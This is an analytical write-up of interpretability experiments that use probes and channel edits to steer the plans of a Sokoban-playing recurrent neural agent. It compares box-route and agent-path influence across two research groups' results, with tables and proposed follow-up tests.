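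Random vectors did worse than trained ones at every network layer and on both kinds of board, but their average success rates still ranged from 4% to 34%. In one condition the mean was 27.8% and the standard deviation 37.9 percentage points, so with only five random probes, some must have diverted the agent often and others hardly ever. Random vectors may sometimes succeed because the boards have only two routes, so anything that disrupts the network's plan for the short one may send the agent along the other. Some of the trained vectors' success could have the same cause, so the gap between trained and random vectors is more informative than the trained success rate alone.

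Taufeeque and colleagues report causal effects without a random control for comparison. In a matching control, each random vector would need to have the same length as the edit at that position, because the edit's length changes with the starting score. Their four probes provide a partial substitute, since edits based on three of them rarely had the specified effect. Evidently, making an edit by this method is not enough by itself to redirect the agent.

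A stricter control for both groups would be a probe trained on something the network represents but that is irrelevant to the next move. Random vectors may mostly point in directions in which the activations hardly vary, and the network may be fairly insensitive to changes in those directions.

### The rest of the old plan

Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the relevant box, target or agent currently occupied. A route covers many squares, and the unedited ones still encode the old plan. For example, if the agent was going to push a box right twice and the edit changes the direction at the box's current square to "up", the next square to the right still encodes a push right, and the square above the box still encodes that no box will leave it. The represented route now goes up one square and stops.

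The network can repair such a plan at every tick, because the unedited squares can influence the edited one again through the filters. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this influence, which contradicts the edit, may explain why the agent refuses to enter a deadlock and why it abandons a poor route once the editing stops. On one nearly empty board, they edited the box routes for the first four steps and the agent followed them. When they stopped at the fifth step, it worked out a shorter route and took it. This needn't be a malfunction, since an agent that keeps replanning should drop a bad route when nothing forces it to continue.

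Bush and colleagues edit more of the board. They mark every square of the short route as "never" and add a direction at the start of the long one. When they left out the "never" edits, the success rate fell, much more for the agent path than for the box routes. Changing the agent path seems to depend heavily on suppressing the old path as well as starting a new one. A test that changes the agent's direction only at its current square may therefore underestimate the influence of the agent path in particular.

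However, Bush and colleagues edit the cell state of only one network layer at a time, so the other two layers can still hold the old route. Edits based on the FAR.AI probes can change all three layers at the chosen square, but they leave most of the old plan in place on the rest of the board.

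## Measured influence of box routes, agent paths, next box and next target

Taufeeque and colleagues compared the four plan layers of the FAR.AI network by editing one square at a time with the matching probe. Edits to the box routes succeeded far more often than edits to the other three layers. They tested on the hard Boxoban puzzles, of which the network normally solves 42.8%, and tuned the edit strength separately for each probe. They used 24,000 data points for the average causal effect and 8,000 for the best case, which requires only one of three alternatives to work.

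| Plan layer | Average causal effect (%) | Best-case causal effect (%) | Best case expected from three independent tries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box routes | 49.3 ± 2.0 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent path | 7.1 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 0.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 5.5 ± 1.0 | 15.1 ± 2.5 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 13.2 ± 2.0 | 13.2 |

Box routes had about 7 times the measured influence of the agent path on average (49.3 vs. 7.1) and about 4 times in the best case (82.5 vs. 20.7).

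The narrower ratio doesn't mean that the agent path does better under a fairer measure, because allowing three tries raises a low score proportionally more than a high one. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)³, if each succeeds independently with probability *p*. When *p* is small, this is close to 3*p*, but a score of 49.3% cannot triple. Three independent tries at the average rates would already bring the ratio down to 4.4 to 1. For the agent path, the next box and the next target, the best-case scores are almost exactly what this formula predicts, so they add very little information to the averages.

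The average is biased against the box routes because it counts refused pushes as failures. Edits to the box routes also require more of the agent. Suppose the agent is to the left of a box and about to push it right. To push the box up instead, it must first walk two steps to the square below the box. To push the box left, it must walk four steps to the far side. An edit to the agent path only has to change the agent's next step. The box routes therefore scored higher even though their test was harder, provided that a box-route edit counts as successful when the box leaves its square in the new direction, as the description of the measure suggests.

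An edit that did nothing would score 0%, since the specified move always differs from the one the agent was going to make. Random moves would score 25% on the agent-path average, so the actual 7.1% is much closer to the score for no effect. The search for the best edit strength should have selected a setting that scored 25% over one that scored 7.1%, so either very strong edits didn't make the agent's actions evenly random or the search didn't test edits that strong.

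The errors are small compared with the gap between box routes and the other three. The difference between the agent path and the next box also exceeds the errors on both measures, but the difference between the next box and the next target does not, so the order of those two is uncertain.

The sizes of the errors seem inconsistent, however. For a rate of 49.3%, 24,000 independent trials would give an error of about 0.6 points, but the reported error of 2.0 fits roughly 2,400 trials. The errors for the next box and next target also look like those of 2,000 to 2,600 trials, while the agent path's error fits the full 24,000. Perhaps the box tests used only steps with a suitable push ahead, or many of their data points came from the same few situations. If the tests used only those steps, the box routes were tested on a more relevant set of steps than the agent path was, which could explain some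 of the gap.

### Easy to read, hard to steer with

A probe's F1 score on a plan layer is a poor guide to how effective edits to that layer will be. The next-box probe has a slightly higher F1 score than the agent-path probe (74.2 against 72.3), but its edits succeed less often (5.5% against 7.1% on average, and 15.1% against 20.7% in the best case). The reversal is modest, and the F1 scores are only roughly comparable because one probe is binary and the other has five classes.

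Differences in F1 score do not match differences in causal effect. The agent-path probe reaches 84% of the box-route probe's F1 score but only 14% of its average causal effect. The next-target probe's F1 score is 20 points below the next-box probe's, but their causal effects are too close to tell apart. If influence depended only on how well a probe could read a plan, the agent path and the next box should both have had effects much closer to that of the box routes.

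### Why edits to the agent path fail

Later parts of the network seem to use the agent path. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent-movement channels directly, without a probe, and scored 53.2%, compared with the probe's best-case score of 20.7%. If the network worked out the agent's moves from the box routes and then never used them, that could explain why a probe might read the agent path easily while editing it had little effect. But in that case, aiming the edit better shouldn't have helped.

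The comparison has two weaknesses. The puzzles may differ, since the 2025 paper uses the medium set by default. Also, an agent that moved at random would score about 58% on this measure, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the network more. But Bush and colleagues also steered the Cambridge agent through whole games by editing its path, and this worked much more reliably than using random vectors, so the agent path probably has some influence of its own.

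The channel edits also suggest that the probe's direction was partly wrong. For box routes, the same change of method raised the score only from 82.5% to 86.3%, and the error ranges overlap. The advantage of box routes over the agent path therefore shrinks from 4:1 to about 1.6:1.

It makes sense that the agent-path probe was impaired more. Every push is also a move of the agent, so during training the probe could predict many of the agent's moves from channels that represent pushes. An edit along its weights also changes those channels at a square where the agent is standing and there is no box to push, so part of the edit is probably wasted. The agent's channels were less useful to the box-route probe, because much of the agent path is walking, which doesn't predict where a box will go.

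Taufeeque and colleagues edited both box routes and agent paths one square at a time, which leaves most of the old plan in place. That can't by itself explain the lower score for agent paths, unless the agent path depends more on its neighbouring squares. There is some sign of this in the Cambridge network, where agent-path edits lost more of their effect than box-route edits did when the old path was left in place. Nobody has repeated the FAR.AI comparison with the old path suppressed.

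That leaves the pushing steps, which the agent-movement channels do not influence, according to the 2025 paper. If the 2024 test included such steps, as the channel test did, the agent-path score is too low, but this is unlikely to be the main problem. If the agent path completely controlled walking and had no influence on pushing, almost four-fifths of the tested steps would have to be pushes to produce a best-case score of 20.7%. If 40% were pushes, the best-case score on the walking steps would be 20.7 / 0.6, or about 35%.

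The ratio of the two scores gives a stronger reason for doubt. If the edits gave complete control over walking, all three alternatives would work at every walking step, and the average would equal the best case. The average is only about a third of the best case, so on steps where any edit worked, usually only one of the three did. Leaving out the steps on which nothing worked would not change this ratio, because both scores would rise by the same factor. The average would then be 7.1 / 20.7, or 34%, still below the 49.3% that box routes average with all their failures included.

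This assumes that both scores come from the same positions, which the numbers of data points suggest but don't prove. Some of the failed alternatives may also have been steps into a wall, which a trained agent has learned to avoid. The low average therefore doesn't show that the agent path has little influence on the choice between two open squares.

When the network has made a hard puzzle unsolvable, the agent walks in cycles until the 120-step limit. The network fails 57% of the hard puzzles, so if solved games took 50 steps on average, about three-quarters of all steps would come from failed games. Taufeeque and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these steps from the causal test. If they kept them, they made many of the agent-path edits while the agent was walking, when its path should matter most, and pushing steps become an even less likely explanation.

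The probe's imprecision explains a good deal of the agent path's weak measured influence, and neither the single-square edit nor the pushing steps can explain all of it. A milder version of the by-product explanation is still possible, in which the network uses the agent path for walking but recomputes it from the box route whenever a push is due, overwriting the edit. Edits would then fail on pushing steps, as they would if the agent path didn't matter there, so the published totals can't distinguish the two possibilities. Separate scores for walking and pushing would show how far the agent path controls walking. Detecting overwriting would require checking whether an edit to the agent path survives from one tick to the next during a push.

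### The next box and the next target

Edits to the next box and next target have a further problem. An edit to a direction can raise "up" and set the competing labels to zero because they are all at the same square, but the competing labels for the next box are on other squares, since only one box on the board should have the label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe editing only the current square of the box or target. If they raised the new box's score and left the old one's alone, the network would represent two next boxes at once, and the agent could easily continue with the old one. Lowering the old box's score as well would be a better test.

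The next-box probe is also more plausibly reading a by-product. For their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 hidden-state channels and found 20 for box movement and 10 for agent movement, but no group for the next box. They noted that one box-movement channel also marks the next target, though "not always". Some of the box-movement channels respond mainly to pushes due within about ten steps, and a box with such a push ahead of it is probably the next one to move. A probe could therefore identify the next box from these channels even if the agent has no separate record of its choice.

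The network must still determine the order of the boxes somehow. Its agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues say that their account of the network doesn't explain how or when the agent switches between boxes. The low score therefore shows only that this particular edit rarely changes the order, and the network may still represent the order and use it. Taufeeque and colleagues report no channel edits for the next box or the next target, so we don't know whether better-aimed edits would help as they did for the agent path.

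The network may have no firm plan for which target comes next. In one training puzzle, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent repeatedly push a box onto a target, remove it and put a second box there. An agent that had assigned a different target to each box shouldn't do this. The behaviour would make sense if the network planned a route from each box to some suitable target and sometimes failed to detect that two routes ended at the same place. But such failures are rare, and in most puzzles the network works out which box goes where.

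### Pushes the agent refuses

About half of the edits to the box routes failed. Most of these failures depended on the direction of the edit rather than its position. If no successful edit led to a deadlock, the 33.2-point difference between the best case and the average is the share of all edits that failed at positions where another direction worked. These edits make up about two-thirds of the failures.

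Some of the failures may have been impossible pushes. When a box can move right, the squares to its left and right are both free, so it can also be pushed left. Pushing it up or down requires free squares above and below it. If there is a wall in either of those squares, two of the three alternatives are impossible, and even perfect control over the box would average only 33% there. Taufeeque and colleagues don't give separate figures for impossible pushes and for pushes the agent could have made but didn't.

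The agent also did not make pushes that were possible but led to naive deadlocks. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the unedited parts of the old route. But a harmless edit contradicts the old route just as much, and the agent often follows it, so the old route alone doesn't explain the difference. The network may have learned to suppress pushes that lead to a deadlock, whatever the rest of the plan contains. The 2025 paper gives this idea some support by mentioning deadlock prevention as one use of negative activations in the channels for imminent moves, although it doesn't work out the mechanism. One could test the two explanations by rewriting the whole route so that it ends at the wall. If the agent still didn't make the push, the leftover route couldn't be the cause.

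### When the editing stops

Successful edits often had only a brief effect because, in most cases, the agent replaced a poor plan with a better one once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing. But when the agent had two equally good options, they could lock it into one. On one board, the agent without edits went right for three steps, came back and then went left. When they made edits along one of the two paths on the first step, the agent took that path without turning back.

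Continued replanning would explain the difference. If one route is clearly better, the network can return to it on any later tick, but replanning doesn't favour the old route when both are equally good. The causal effects in the table come from ordinary puzzles, where the edited move was usually worse than the one it replaced. They therefore measure how often an edit could make the network choose a worse move, which is harder than changing its choice between equally good moves.

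## Hand-built puzzles that test the order

A hand-built puzzle can leave the agent a single open decision, so that an edit to one plan layer could lead to a clearly different choice. On an ordinary puzzle, the experimenter can't choose which decisions are open when an edit takes effect. The agent may be in the middle of a push, on the only path to a box, or free to go either way. Both groups built puzzles with a single open decision. The FAR.AI group concluded that box routes come before the agent path, while the Cambridge group had more success with edits to the agent path.

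### Two demonstrations on the FAR.AI network

The agent turned back after three steps on a board with a single box next to its target and two equally good paths for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent-path probe to make edits that caused the agent to commit to the right-hand or the left-hand path.

The box's route can't determine which path the agent takes, because the box needs only one push and the agent can get into position for it by either path.

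The second board is nearly empty, so the box can reach its target by many routes. The researchers used the box-route probe to make their edits, and the agent followed them for four steps but replanned once the edits stopped.

Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the agent-path probe has less influence where several viable paths exist, and that the box-route probe then guides the agent better. They conclude that the agent follows the box routes first "when available" and uses its own path as "secondary guidance".

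The demonstrations support this only weakly. They consist of three edited runs on two boards, and the two plan layers never conflicted on the same board. Taufeeque and colleagues did not edit both layers in the same run to specify different moves, which would test priority most directly. They give no success rates for the claim that agent-path edits lose influence when several paths are viable, and the first board, where such an edit worked, already has two viable paths. Both boards would fit a narrower claim that the box route determines the next step whenever it is relevant to that step, and the agent path determines whatever the box route leaves open. This may be what the words "when available" mean.

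Editing more of a route can make the change last. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) took a puzzle with one box and two routes, of lengths 13 and 7, and wrote all but the last two arrows of each route into the network's starting state. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one. When they left out three arrows of the long route and two of the short one, the network kept the short route.

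The edits changed only the starting state, yet the long route persisted. On the nearly empty board, each edit covered only the box's current square, so the network probably never had a complete alternative to its preferred route. The evidence is limited to one puzzle of each kind, but box-route edits may fade partly because they are so incomplete.

### A short way and a long way

Bush and colleagues drew 25 designs for each of two types of puzzle, then rotated and mirrored each design to get eight versions, or 200 puzzles per type. In these puzzles, the agent takes the shorter of two options by default, and the edits are meant to make it take the longer one. The network's filters have no built-in symmetry, so an edit could work on one version of a design and fail on another, but 25 designs per type is still a small sample.

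In an Agent-Shortcut puzzle, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. For example, a wall might have a near gap and a far gap, with all the boxes behind it. The agent can push the boxes in the same way whichever gap it chooses.

In a Box-Shortcut puzzle, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. The choice also affects how far the agent walks. Suppose the target is three squares to the right of the box, the agent stands on the box's left, and the long route goes one square up, three right and one down. The short route takes three moves, all of them pushes. The long route takes eleven, because it needs five pushes and the agent must walk two steps to get into position each time before pushing the box up, right and down.

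For the agent path, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "never" at the squares of the short path, and the weights for the right direction at the first square of the long path. For the box routes, they added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the box's starting square. They repeated the "never" edits at every step of the game, but stopped the directional edit once the agent stepped onto the first square of the long path or pushed the box off its starting square. They counted a success only if the agent solved the whole puzzle by the longer option.

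### Success at each network layer

The table gives the success rates, with the standard deviation over five trained or five random probes. The final column, calculated from the other two, gives the trained probes' improvement over the random rate as a share of the largest possible improvement (100% minus the random rate).

| Edit | Network layer | Trained probes (%) | Random probes (%) | Distance covered (%) |
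| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent path (Agent-Shortcut) | 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 92 |
| | 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 86 |
| | 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 98 |
| Box routes (Box-Shortcut) | 1 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 36 |
| | 2 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 60 |
| | 3 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 | 80 |

Agent-path edits succeeded more often than box-route edits at every network layer. At network layer 3, trained probes beat random ones by 71.0 points for the agent path and 76.5 for box routes. The agent-path gain was smaller because random probes already succeeded 27.8% of the time, which limited the possible gain to 72.2 points.

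The success rates of the random probes vary widely. For the agent path at network layer 3, the mean and standard deviation imply that at least one of the five random probes succeeded in at least about 69% of the puzzles. The experimenters placed that probe's vectors all along the short path, which may have damaged the old plan.

For box routes, edits succeed more often at each successive network layer. Network layer 3 runs last before the move, so the rest of the network is less able to restore the old route after an edit there. An edit's success therefore depends partly on which network layer it is made in, regardless of which plan layer it changes.

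The errors in the table reflect differences between probes, not the uncertainty from having only 25 designs. The figure of 98.8 ± 0.0 is also odd. With 200 puzzles, each one counts for half a percentage point, so five probes with identical results would give 98.5 or 99.0. Perhaps Bush and colleagues left some puzzles out of the count, since 158 successes out of 160 would round to 98.8%. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with the box routes.

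The edits also changed the plan that the probes decoded. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan after four steps followed the long route instead of the short one. This is weak evidence at the edited squares, because the edit consists of the probe's own weights. The arrows along the rest of the long route are stronger evidence, because only its first square received a directional edit and the network must have produced the others itself.

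### Leaving out the "never" edits

When Bush and colleagues kept only the directional edit, success fell much further for the agent path than for the box routes. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, and that its planning of the agent path depends more on which squares to avoid.

Another possible explanation is that the two labels record different things. The box label records how a box leaves a square, so the directional edit falls on the box's starting square, where the short and long routes split, and competes with the old direction there. The agent label records how the agent arrives on a square, so the directional edit falls on the first square of the long path and leaves the old direction unchanged on the first square of the short path. Without the "never" edits, the network then represents both the long path and the shorter old one.

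If this is right, the larger loss for the agent path is weak evidence about how the network plans. It is also less relevant to the FAR.AI test than it first seems. The FAR.AI agent label is an exit label, so edits to it replace the old direction at the agent's current position. Repeating the Cambridge experiment with an exit label would show which explanation is correct.

### Both edits on the same puzzles

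In the shortcut experiments, the agent-path rates and the box-route rates come from different puzzles. A third set, which Bush and colleagues call Cutoff puzzles, allows the two rates to be compared on the same boards. It also has 200 puzzles, made from 25 designs.

A Cutoff puzzle has a corridor with a target at its entrance and a box beside that target. A second box and target are at the far end. The agent starts close to the first box and should push it out of the way, then enter the corridor. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target is tempting, but it blocks the corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable.

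Without extra thinking steps or edits, the agent solved none of the 200 puzzles. With several thinking steps before its first move, it solved the vast majority, so the network can find the solution but needs extra time. Bush and colleagues tried to get the same improvement with edits instead of extra time. The agent-path edit put an arrow on the target at the entrance, as if the agent already planned to walk into the corridor. The box-route edit put an arrow on the first box's square, pointing out of the way. A third version combined the two. They repeated the edits at every tick until the agent moved the first box, and counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the puzzle.

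These edits enabled the agent to solve puzzles that it otherwise failed, but which plan layer was better to edit depended on the network layer, even with the same puzzles and definition of success. At network layer 2, agent-path edits were highly successful, while box-route edits did no better than random vectors. At network layer 3, box-route edits were much more successful than agent-path edits.

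Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans at network layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3. An arrow into the corridor at layer 2 would conflict with the plan to put a box in the entrance, and the network would drop that plan. Layer 3 would be too late for this check, but the network could still update the box routes there. This explanation fits the results, although the researchers didn't trace the conflict detection itself.

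The agent-path edit on these puzzles has no "never" part, so suppressing an old path isn't always necessary. The edit also changed what the agent did with a box, so the agent path can influence the box routes. A strict hierarchy with box routes on top would not allow this.

### Why the two orders differ

On the standard puzzles, edits to the box routes had about seven times the average effect of edits to the agent path. On the shortcut puzzles, edits to the agent path had the larger effect, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

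| | Standard puzzles (FAR.AI) | Shortcut puzzles (Cambridge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit | smallest change that reaches a target score | plain addition of the probe's weights |
| Network layers edited | up to three together | one at a time |
| Squares edited | current square of the agent or box | the short option and one square of the long one |
| Success | the specified move | the whole puzzle, solved by the long option |
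| What competes with an agent-path edit | often the next planned push | only the shorter walk |

The networks differ too. The FAR.AI agent's penalty for each step in training was ten times as large, which might make it more resistant to detours. But the total penalty for a detour differs much less, because both agents also lose value by finishing late. Suppose an agent is twenty steps from the end and a detour adds ten more. At a discount factor of 0.97, the delay lowers the present value of the finishing bonus from 5.4 to 4.0 for either agent. The extra step penalties come to only about 0.05 for the Cambridge agent and 0.48 for the FAR.AI agent, so the detour reduces their discounted returns by about 1.5 and 1.9 in total. Resistance to long detours should also hinder both kinds of edit, so it doesn't explain why their order changes, though other differences between the networks might.

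The number of squares edited is a better candidate explanation than the form of the edit, because only the Cambridge edits suppress the old path beyond the current square. The form of the edit doesn't obviously favour the agent path, since a fixed strength could help either plan layer.

The success criterion in the Cambridge experiment probably lowers the success rate for box routes. To succeed with a long box route, the agent has to make a series of pushes and walk round the box at each turn, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A wrong turn while walking the long path usually adds only a few steps. An edit that changes the first push but not the rest of the route fails under the Cambridge rule but could count as a success in the FAR.AI test.

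The most important difference may be how much the box route constrains the agent's path. In an Agent-Shortcut puzzle, the agent can make the same pushes whichever path it takes, so the edit is consistent with the box routes. In an ordinary puzzle, the agent must reach the square behind the box to make the next planned push. If only one short path leads there, the box route and the walls together determine the agent's next step. During a push, the box route alone determines it. In both cases, an edit to the agent's path conflicts with the rest of the plan, and the network can correct it.

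This explanation is an inference from the experiments' designs, and neither group has tested it. It fits what Taufeeque and colleagues found inside the FAR.AI network, where the agent-movement channels copy the planned pushes and add the agent's walk to the box. It also fits one of their channel experiments, in which edits to the box-movement channels alone succeeded 86.3% of the time and edits to both the box- and agent-movement channels succeeded 88.1% of the time, a difference within the error. Once the box route specifies the new move, the agent path seems to have little further effect, although scores this high leave little room for improvement.

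Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans mainly with box routes. Even if this is true, edits to the agent's path could often succeed when they fall on a part of the walk that the box routes don't determine.

The low scores on standard puzzles are also compatible with this explanation. On open floor, usually at most two first steps lead to a given square by a shortest path, so one of the three alternatives to the agent's chosen step may be equally good. Suppose that agent-path edits worked only for such alternatives, and that one existed on 20.7% of the tested steps. The best-case score would then be 20.7% and the average a third of that, or 6.9%, which is close to the measured 7.1%. But three independent attempts, each with a small chance of success, would give almost the same two numbers, so the match can't confirm the explanation.

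### Testing the explanation

The explanation can be tested on ordinary puzzles because each step onto a neighbouring free square changes the shortest walking distance to the next push by exactly one. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so the distance cannot stay the same. A step closer to the push keeps the total walk as short as possible, while a step away adds two steps to it. A standard shortest-path search on the board can sort all the alternatives into these two groups without looking at the network.

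The experimenter would use only time steps when the agent is walking, suppress the old path and edit the agent path towards one alternative at a time. If box routes limit what the agent path can determine, the edits should succeed often when the alternative keeps the walk equally short and rarely when it adds two steps. Similar success rates in both groups would be evidence against this explanation.

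A large difference would still leave some doubt about whether box routes have priority, because the network might reject longer walks for their length alone. To test these explanations separately, the experimenter could edit both plan layers at once so that they disagree. For example, the box route could require a push from below the box while the agent path led to its left side. If box routes have priority, the agent should go below the box. But if the new box route allows two equally short walks, editing the agent path should still be able to change which one the agent takes.

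The FAR.AI network could also play the shortcut puzzles with the Cambridge edits. If agent-path edits then succeeded more often than box-route edits, the difference between the networks could not explain the reversed order. If box-route edits still did better, that would be evidence against the explanation based on undecided walks, at least for that network.

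## How box routes become the agent's next move

If box routes limit what the agent path can determine, the network should have connections that carry planned pushes into the agent path. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found such connections in the FAR.AI network and traced them to the agent's next move. They examined the network one channel at a time instead of relying on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues presented another version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at ICLR 2026.

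### What each channel records

Each channel of a network layer's output amounts to a map of the board, and the three layers have 96 such maps in total. Taufeeque and colleagues watched these maps during play, guessed what each one recorded, and tested their guesses.

| Group | Channels | What they record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave the square |
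| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined path | 29 | planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | the agent's next move, at its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the agent's next move, at every square |
| Entity | 8 | the targets, and sometimes the boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. Some of them mainly record imminent moves, due within about ten steps, while others record more distant ones.

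Networks often spread a feature over many channels, so it wasn't obvious that single channels would have such clear meanings. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for spread-out features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Every interpretable feature they found already had a channel of its own. The four single channels for the agent's next move scored an average of 5.9 F1 points higher than the autoencoder's features. These are the pooled next-action channels of the later paper, which numbers the network layers from 0 instead of 1.

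To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and later moves. The predictions correlated with the actual activations at 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels (including the next-action ones) and 48% for combined channels. With the board contents alone, the correlations were 21%, 13% and 23%. Including future moves also raised the correlation for unlabelled channels, from 16% to 40%. Some of these channels probably carry part of the plan, so the labels don't cleanly separate path channels from the rest.

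In the list of channels, nine of the 20 box channels are in the first network layer, seven in the second and four in the third. Of the 10 agent channels, two are in the first layer, five in the second and three in the third. All eight next-action channels are in the third layer. These counts fit a sequence from box routes to the agent's path to its next move, but they don't prove it, because the first layer also receives the third layer's output from the previous tick, so information can travel back.

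According to the paper's informal notes, four of the ten agent channels record only steps on which the agent isn't pushing, and at least three record pushes as well. So the network seems to represent some of the agent's walking separately from the box routes. The F1 scores of the agent-path probes could not show this because they combined walking with pushing. Most agent channels mark the squares the agent will leave, which is the FAR.AI convention, but one marks the squares it will arrive on, as the Cambridge agent label does.

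### Erasing what the channels remember

To find out which channels carry a plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network from a blank state on the previous observation and copied the resulting activations into one group of channels, leaving the others alone. This erased any older information from the edited group but kept what the network could work out in a single move.

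Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium puzzles by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the 37 other channels. These figures seem to be shares of the normal solve rate, since the paper describes a network that solves nothing as having dropped by 100%. The normal rate on medium puzzles is 76.6%, so it would have fallen to about 32% for all 59 path channels, 45% for the 37 path channels and 69% for the 37 other channels.

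The 37 other channels include the next-action channels, which the network recomputes at every move. The small drop therefore means that these channels carry little information from one move to the next, not that the agent could do without them.

This experiment doesn't show whether box routes take priority over the agent path, because it didn't erase the memory of the box and agent channels separately. Erasing them separately would be a useful extension. If the network recomputes the agent path from the box routes at every move, erasing only the agent channels' memory should do little harm, while erasing only the box channels' memory should do a lot.

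### From a planned push to a step

The clearest link between the two plan layers runs from channel L1H17, which records downward pushes, to channel L1H18, which records the agent's downward steps. (L1 is the middle network layer, counting from 0, and the number after H is the channel.) The filter between them copies each planned push one square up, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down.

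L1H17 marks a push with a strongly *negative* activation, and L1H18 marks a step with a positive one. The connection changes the sign by means of the gates. At each square, a network layer computes

*c* = *f* *c*′ + *i* *j* and *h* = *o* tanh(*c*),

where *c*′ is the old cell state, *c* the new one and *h* the output, in which the path channels are found. The new content *i* and the output gate *o* lie between −1 and 1, while the gates *f* and *j* lie between 0 and 1. A negative L1H17 pushes *i* and *o* down and *j* up. Suppose that the inputs to *i* and *o* are −2, the input to *j* is +2 and the old content is negligible. Then *i* and *o* are both −0.96, *j* is 0.88 and *c* is −0.85. The output is −0.96 × tanh(−0.85), or about 0.67. Two negative numbers have produced a positive mark on the agent's map.

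Two corners of the filter have weights of the opposite sign, so a push planned in a neighbouring column weakens the copy. Taufeeque and colleagues say this helps pick one path when the box could go down several parallel ones.

The copied pushes don't include the agent's walk to the box. The agent channels add this walk with their own extension filters, which lengthen a path square by square and stop at boxes and at the agent. Together, the pushes and the walk make a complete agent path.

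The row of five squares used earlier shows the whole chain. The agent has to walk from square 1 to square 2 and then push the box from square 3 to square 5. Ignoring the small offsets between channels and board, the maps for "right" should look like this before the first move:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | agent | empty | box | empty | target |
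| Box movement | | | right | right | |
| Agent movement, copied pushes only | | right | right | | |
| Agent movement, with the walk added | right | right | right | | |
| Grid next action | right | | | | |
| Pooled next action | right | right | right | right | right |

Reducing three arrows to one is the hardest step, because the network has to isolate the arrow at the agent's current square. Some gates of the grid next-action channels subtract box channels from agent channels. In the row, subtracting the copied pushes on squares 2 and 3 from the full agent path leaves only square 1. After the agent moves to square 2, the same subtraction would leave nothing, since every remaining move is a push. But subtracting the box route in its original position, on squares 3 and 4, would then leave a positive value only on square 2.

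At the first tick, channel L2H27 marks the agent's square, which makes the next-action channels accumulate activation there. Each agent channel suppresses the next-action channels for the other three directions so that the mark doesn't activate all four. For rightward moves, a channel that records the agent's more distant steps subtracts them from the next-action map.

By the second tick, the grid next-action channel for the chosen direction is strongly active at the agent's square. Max-pooling then takes the highest value on that map and spreads it over the whole board, so the matching pooled channel is active everywhere at the third tick. The pooled channel for "left" is L2H27, which helps to locate the agent at the first tick and indicates a leftward move at the third.

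The pooled channels pass the move to a fully connected network that produces the move probabilities. This final network has separate weights for every square, which make up about 0.8 million of the agent's 1.29 million weights. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes that read the last network layer and pool their outputs over the board. The probes matched the final network's choice of move 77.9% of the time on medium puzzles. With them, the agent could also solve some boards larger than 10×10, which the final network can't process. Most of the decision is therefore made before the final network runs.

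After the agent moves, filters that read the new board cancel the arrow it just used. In the row, this removes the arrow on square 1, and the next two moves come from the copied pushes. The box route therefore supplies two of the three moves directly. It also influences the first, because the walk has to end behind the box.

### How general the copying is

The copying weights are better evidence than any probe score that the agent path depends on the box routes, because they connect the two representations. But the detailed example covers only one pair of channels and one direction. Setting the copying weights to zero during play would test the dependence. If the agent path depends on them, it should lose its pushing moves but keep at least part of the walk, unless other connections in the network have the same effect.

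Influence may also run from the agent path to box routes, as well as from box routes to the agent path. On the Cutoff puzzles, editing the Cambridge network's agent path changed what the agent did with a box. The same influence may exist in the FAR.AI network, where the combined channels mix box and agent moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points and sorted their channels automatically. Each network had 21 to 28 box channels, six to eight agent channels and three or four next-action channels of each kind. These counts are rough. On the original network, the same method found 31 box channels and seven agent channels, while inspection found 20 and 10. Still, all five networks developed the groups that the chain requires, with many more channels for boxes than for the agent, so the division is less likely to be an accident of one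 training run. This doesn't establish that the other networks copy pushes in the same way, or that edits to their plan layers would rank in the same order.

### What happens when the channels are edited

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels causally by collecting 10,000 steps of play and changing each group's activations to specify a different move. They counted a success if they could make the agent take any of the alternative moves, as in the best-case test of the probes.

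| What they edited | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Box-route probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-path probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

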